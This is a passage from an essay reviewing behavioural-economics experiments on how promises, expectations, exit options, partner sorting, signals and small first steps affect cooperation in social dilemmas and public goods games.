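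To separate expectations from promises, He and colleagues first worked out how often people who could not make a promise cooperated, given what they expected. At those rates, about 62 percent of the people who had talked freely would have cooperated, given their expectations, but 77 percent did. He and colleagues attribute the extra 15 points to people feeling bound by their promises, and the other 41 points of the total rise to people being better able to tell whether their partner would cooperate. Expectations would therefore account for about three-quarters of the rise.

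That share is probably too high. People made their second forecast after choosing and weren't paid for accuracy, so those who had decided to cooperate may have assumed that their partner had too. He and colleagues reply that the forecasts were fairly accurate after a conversation, which they would not be if people were only describing their own intentions. But partners who had talked freely tended to make the same choice (a correlation of 0.47), so people who assumed their partner had chosen as they did would often have been right.

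In an experiment in Namibia, by contrast, people who discussed the game gave more without expecting others to give more. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, had 216 villagers play a single public goods game in groups of four, with ten coins each. Those who did not talk gave 3.3 coins on average. Those who discussed farming before they heard about the game gave 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who discussed the game itself gave 5.5. Before choosing, everyone guessed what the others would give, with a bonus for a correct guess, and the average guess was about the same in all three conditions.

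Hoenow and Pourviseh conclude that the villagers felt bound by their own promises, whatever they expected of the others. That may not be the full explanation, because these villagers weren't too pessimistic to begin with. In every condition they expected the others to give more than they did, and the gap was widest where people had not discussed the game. Discussion brought contributions closer to expectations that were already fairly high. It also made guesses more accurate. After discussing the game, 56 percent guessed correctly, compared with 33 percent of those who had not talked. Discussion may have left some villagers expecting the same amount but more certain of it, which would matter to the cautious players in Hashidate's model.

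Most of these villagers already knew each other, while the players in Amsterdam were mostly strangers. In Namibia, talking helped most in groups whose members were not close, and it had no clear effect in groups made up only of friends and relatives. Talking may change expectations mainly among people who have little other information about each other.

*Beyond Colors* (Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni, 2025) studied Italian and foreign students at an Italian university and found that communication did not significantly increase cooperation unless the students exchanged promises. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019), individuals and two-person teams played a trust game. Teams promised to cooperate as often as individuals did, but regularly broke their promises. When teammates could not talk to each other, teams kept their promises more often than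 individuals did, so teammates may have talked each other out of keeping them.

Most of these experiments involved a single choice, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. Balliet compared repeated games in which people talked beforehand with games in which they talked while playing, and found no statistically significant difference. This suggests that cooperation can outlast the conversation for at least some rounds, though the two kinds of game came from different experiments. Ending fines seems riskier than ending conversation. Norbert Kerr's chapter *Social Dilemmas* (2012) describes evidence that people who have been subject to sanctions may trust each other less and cooperate less once the sanctions are removed, perhaps because they took the sanctions as a sign that others had no better reason to cooperate.

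### Groups that people can leave

A pessimist who has to belong to a group may defect to protect himself. If he can work alone, he can protect himself without letting anyone down. In *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024) tested how this option affects the people who stay in the group.

In an experiment in Tokyo, 191 students each received 10 points per game. In groups of five, each member could keep the points or contribute them. If enough members contributed, all five received 30 points, including any who had kept their own. If too few did, the contributors lost their points. In half of the games, students could also leave before the groups formed and take a guaranteed 20 points.

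Suppose a group effort succeeds only if all five members contribute. A member who can't leave gets 30 points by cooperating if the other four also cooperate, and nothing if any of them defects, while defecting always gives him 10. He should cooperate if he thinks each of the others is at least 76 percent likely to do so. If he can leave with 20 points, that threshold for joining and cooperating rises to 90 percent. But leaving with 20 always beats joining and defecting, so he can also infer that anyone who joins probably means to cooperate.

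When only two or four of the five have to contribute, some people may still join to free ride. Even so, cooperation within the groups was higher in all three versions when people could leave.

The rise could have come entirely from pessimists leaving, without anyone changing how they played. Mori and colleagues could check this because every student played each game both with and without the option to leave. They compared what the students who stayed did with what the same students did when they could not leave. The last column below shows the part of the rise that remains after subtracting these students' own change.

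| Members who had to pay in | Share who left | Total rise in cooperation within groups | Rise among those who stayed | Rise due to others leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 16 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| 4 of 5 | 49% | 22 points | 9 points | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 30% | 21 points | 14 points | 7 points |

Both explanations are partly right. Students who expected little cooperation were more likely to leave, and so were those who had defected when they had to stay. But some who stayed switched from defecting to cooperating, and their expectations tended to rise at the same time. The 8-point figure among those who stayed in the two-of-five game could be due to chance, while the other two are statistically significant.

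Students gave their forecasts before they chose and could earn money for accuracy, so this is better evidence about expectations than most. It still doesn't prove that the new expectations caused the new choices, because students who had already decided to join and cooperate might have assumed that others who joined had decided the same.

The chance that a group would succeed rose from 30 percent to nearly 100 percent when all five had to pay in. When only two had to, most groups would have succeeded anyway, and so many people settled for 20 points that average earnings across everyone fell. Leaving also doesn't correct a pessimist's beliefs because, like a first mover who defects in the London game, he doesn't find out how the others would have treated him.

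The method also works only if people who leave stay out of the group. Mori and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Gross and De Dreu in which villagers could build a shared dam or protect only their own houses. Those who protected themselves left fewer people to pay for the dam, which made the village less likely to build it. In a second experiment, with 182 people in Osaka, Mori and colleagues sometimes put people who had chosen to leave back into groups, where they took up a place but contributed nothing. Only 29 percent chose to leave when leavers were never put back, compared with 66 percent when half of them were. People also expected less cooperation when leavers could be put back. An option to leave might therefore help a new business find committed partners, but it doesn't suit climate change, because nobody can leave the group affected.

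Each student in Tokyo played each game once and saw no results until the end. The students who became more optimistic with the option had been more pessimistic about the same game without it, so their optimism seems to depend on having it. Whether this would last through a few successful rounds is unknown. Mori and colleagues point out that people who see each other's choices may come to share expectations, which would leave fewer pessimists to filter out.

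### Grouping people with their like

An organiser can also decide who plays with whom. In 2005 Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni ranked people by what they had given in a single public goods game, then grouped high, middling and low contributors separately and told them so. *Making good cider out of bad apples* (Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that high contributors gave more than they did in randomly formed groups, as one would expect of conditional cooperators who had just heard that the others were generous. Surprisingly, low contributors also gave more.

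Gächter and Thöni suggested that low contributors may have realised that they had nobody to free ride on and would earn more only if they cooperated. Another possibility is that some suspected the others were disheartened conditional cooperators, whom the ranking did not separate from free riders. They would then have had a selfish reason to contribute for a while to encourage the others.

Nagatsu and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity with the strategy method. They classed players as selfish if they never offered more than 5 of their 20 tokens, whatever a partner gave, and most of these players had offered nothing. They then paired selfish players with each other and conditional cooperators with each other. Only some players knew their partner's type.

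Each token in the pot paid each player 0.75, so two players who gave everything earned 30 each and two who gave nothing earned 20 each. Pairs stayed together for ten rounds. Everyone then changed partners and played ten more. In each of these rounds, both players first stated how much they expected their partner to give, and the partner saw this number before choosing.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | First nine rounds, no signals | Tenth round | First nine rounds, with signals | Tenth round |
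|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, knew the partner's type (10 people) | 5.9 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| Selfish, did not know (8 people) | 10.3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Conditional cooperators, knew (12 people) | 16.7 | 13.7 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Conditional cooperators, did not know (16 people) | 14.6 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Without signals, selfish players gave less if they knew that their partner was selfish too. With nine pairs in all, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the knowledge helped. With signals, the selfish players who knew their partner's type gave almost everything, as much as the conditional cooperators did. Those who did not know gave no more with signals than without, so neither the signals nor the fresh start can explain the rise by itself.

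These players had no reason to think well of each other, since each knew that his partner had offered next to nothing when asked in advance, and that his partner knew the same about him. But a player who reads in a signal that his partner expects 20 tokens from him can infer that the partner has noticed the gain from cooperating and thinks he has noticed it too. Nagatsu and colleagues call this "solution thinking". It resembles team reasoning, except that each player is trying to make money for himself. For such players, a shared expectation of cooperation seems to matter more than a good opinion of the partner's motives.

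In the first round with signals, the selfish players who knew each other's type expected 11.7 tokens on average and gave 12.1. By the eighth round, all of them expected 20 and gave 20. In the tenth and last round, when there was no later round to protect, they still said they expected 16.2 tokens but gave 0.2. Some may have stated a high number only to keep their partner giving, since the partner saw it and nobody paid them for accuracy. Conditional cooperators gave only slightly less in the last round than before.

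Nagatsu and colleagues never removed the signals while the game continued, so they can't tell whether the pairs would have kept cooperating without them. It is also odd that such a limited signal worked, because Hoenow and Pourviseh cite several experiments in which players who could only announce their intended contributions as numbers gave no more than players who announced nothing. Telling a partner what you expect of them may work better than telling them what you will do, as Nagatsu and colleagues predict, but the group that improved had only ten people, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

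### Small first steps

Another advantage for the pairs in Aarhus was that they could test trust at little risk. A player who gave all 20 tokens to a partner who gave nothing earned 15 points instead of 20. If the partner followed his example, each of them gained 10 points in every later round. He could also have started by giving 4 tokens, which risked only one point.

Playing first for small stakes can change a player's decision even if he is quite pessimistic. Suppose the player with guilt worth 3 points thinks there is a 40 percent chance that his partner is a cooperator who will stop if let down, and a 60 percent chance that the partner always defects. In a single game he defects, because his threshold for cooperating is 50 percent. Now suppose they first play the same game for a tenth of the stakes, with a tenth of the guilt.

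| What he does | If the partner is a cooperator | If the partner always defects | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in the small game, then copies the partner | 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.92 |
| Defects in both games | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 1.14 |

He should now cooperate in the small game, even if he thinks only one partner in twenty is a cooperator, because he can use what he learns from it when he plays the large one. Lower stakes alone would not have this effect, because they shrink the possible gain as much as the possible loss.

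The weakness is that a free rider can cooperate when the stakes are small and defect when they are large. If half of the defectors did this, a player who met cooperation in the small game would raise his estimate of the chance that his partner is a true cooperator from 40 to 57 percent, high enough for him to proceed. If all of them did, he would learn nothing from the small game. The selfish pairs in Aarhus illustrate the risk, since their cooperation in nine rounds did not predict what they did in the tenth.

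When one player leads and the other follows, only the leader takes a risk. In the London game that risk was worth taking on average, but few first movers took it unless they had to guess beforehand how others would respond. Cooperating first can test whether others will cooperate in return, but even a test that risks little doesn't help people who don't think of trying it. The leader also needs more than one round to use what he learns. In Trento, where players could send tokens first in repeated rounds, many who had initially returned cooperation stopped doing so.

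People who do keep testing each other need some tolerance for mistakes. Suppose two players each copy the other's last move, and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, the first copies him in the round after, and they take turns defecting until another accident ends the cycle or leaves them both defecting. Kerr's chapter describes experiments by Paul Van Lange and his colleagues in which chance sometimes made a player look less cooperative than he had meant to be. Players took these accidents as signs of bad intent and cooperated less. Partners who gave back slightly more than they had received sustained cooperation better than those who gave back exactly the same amount. Being able to explain what had gone wrong also helped.
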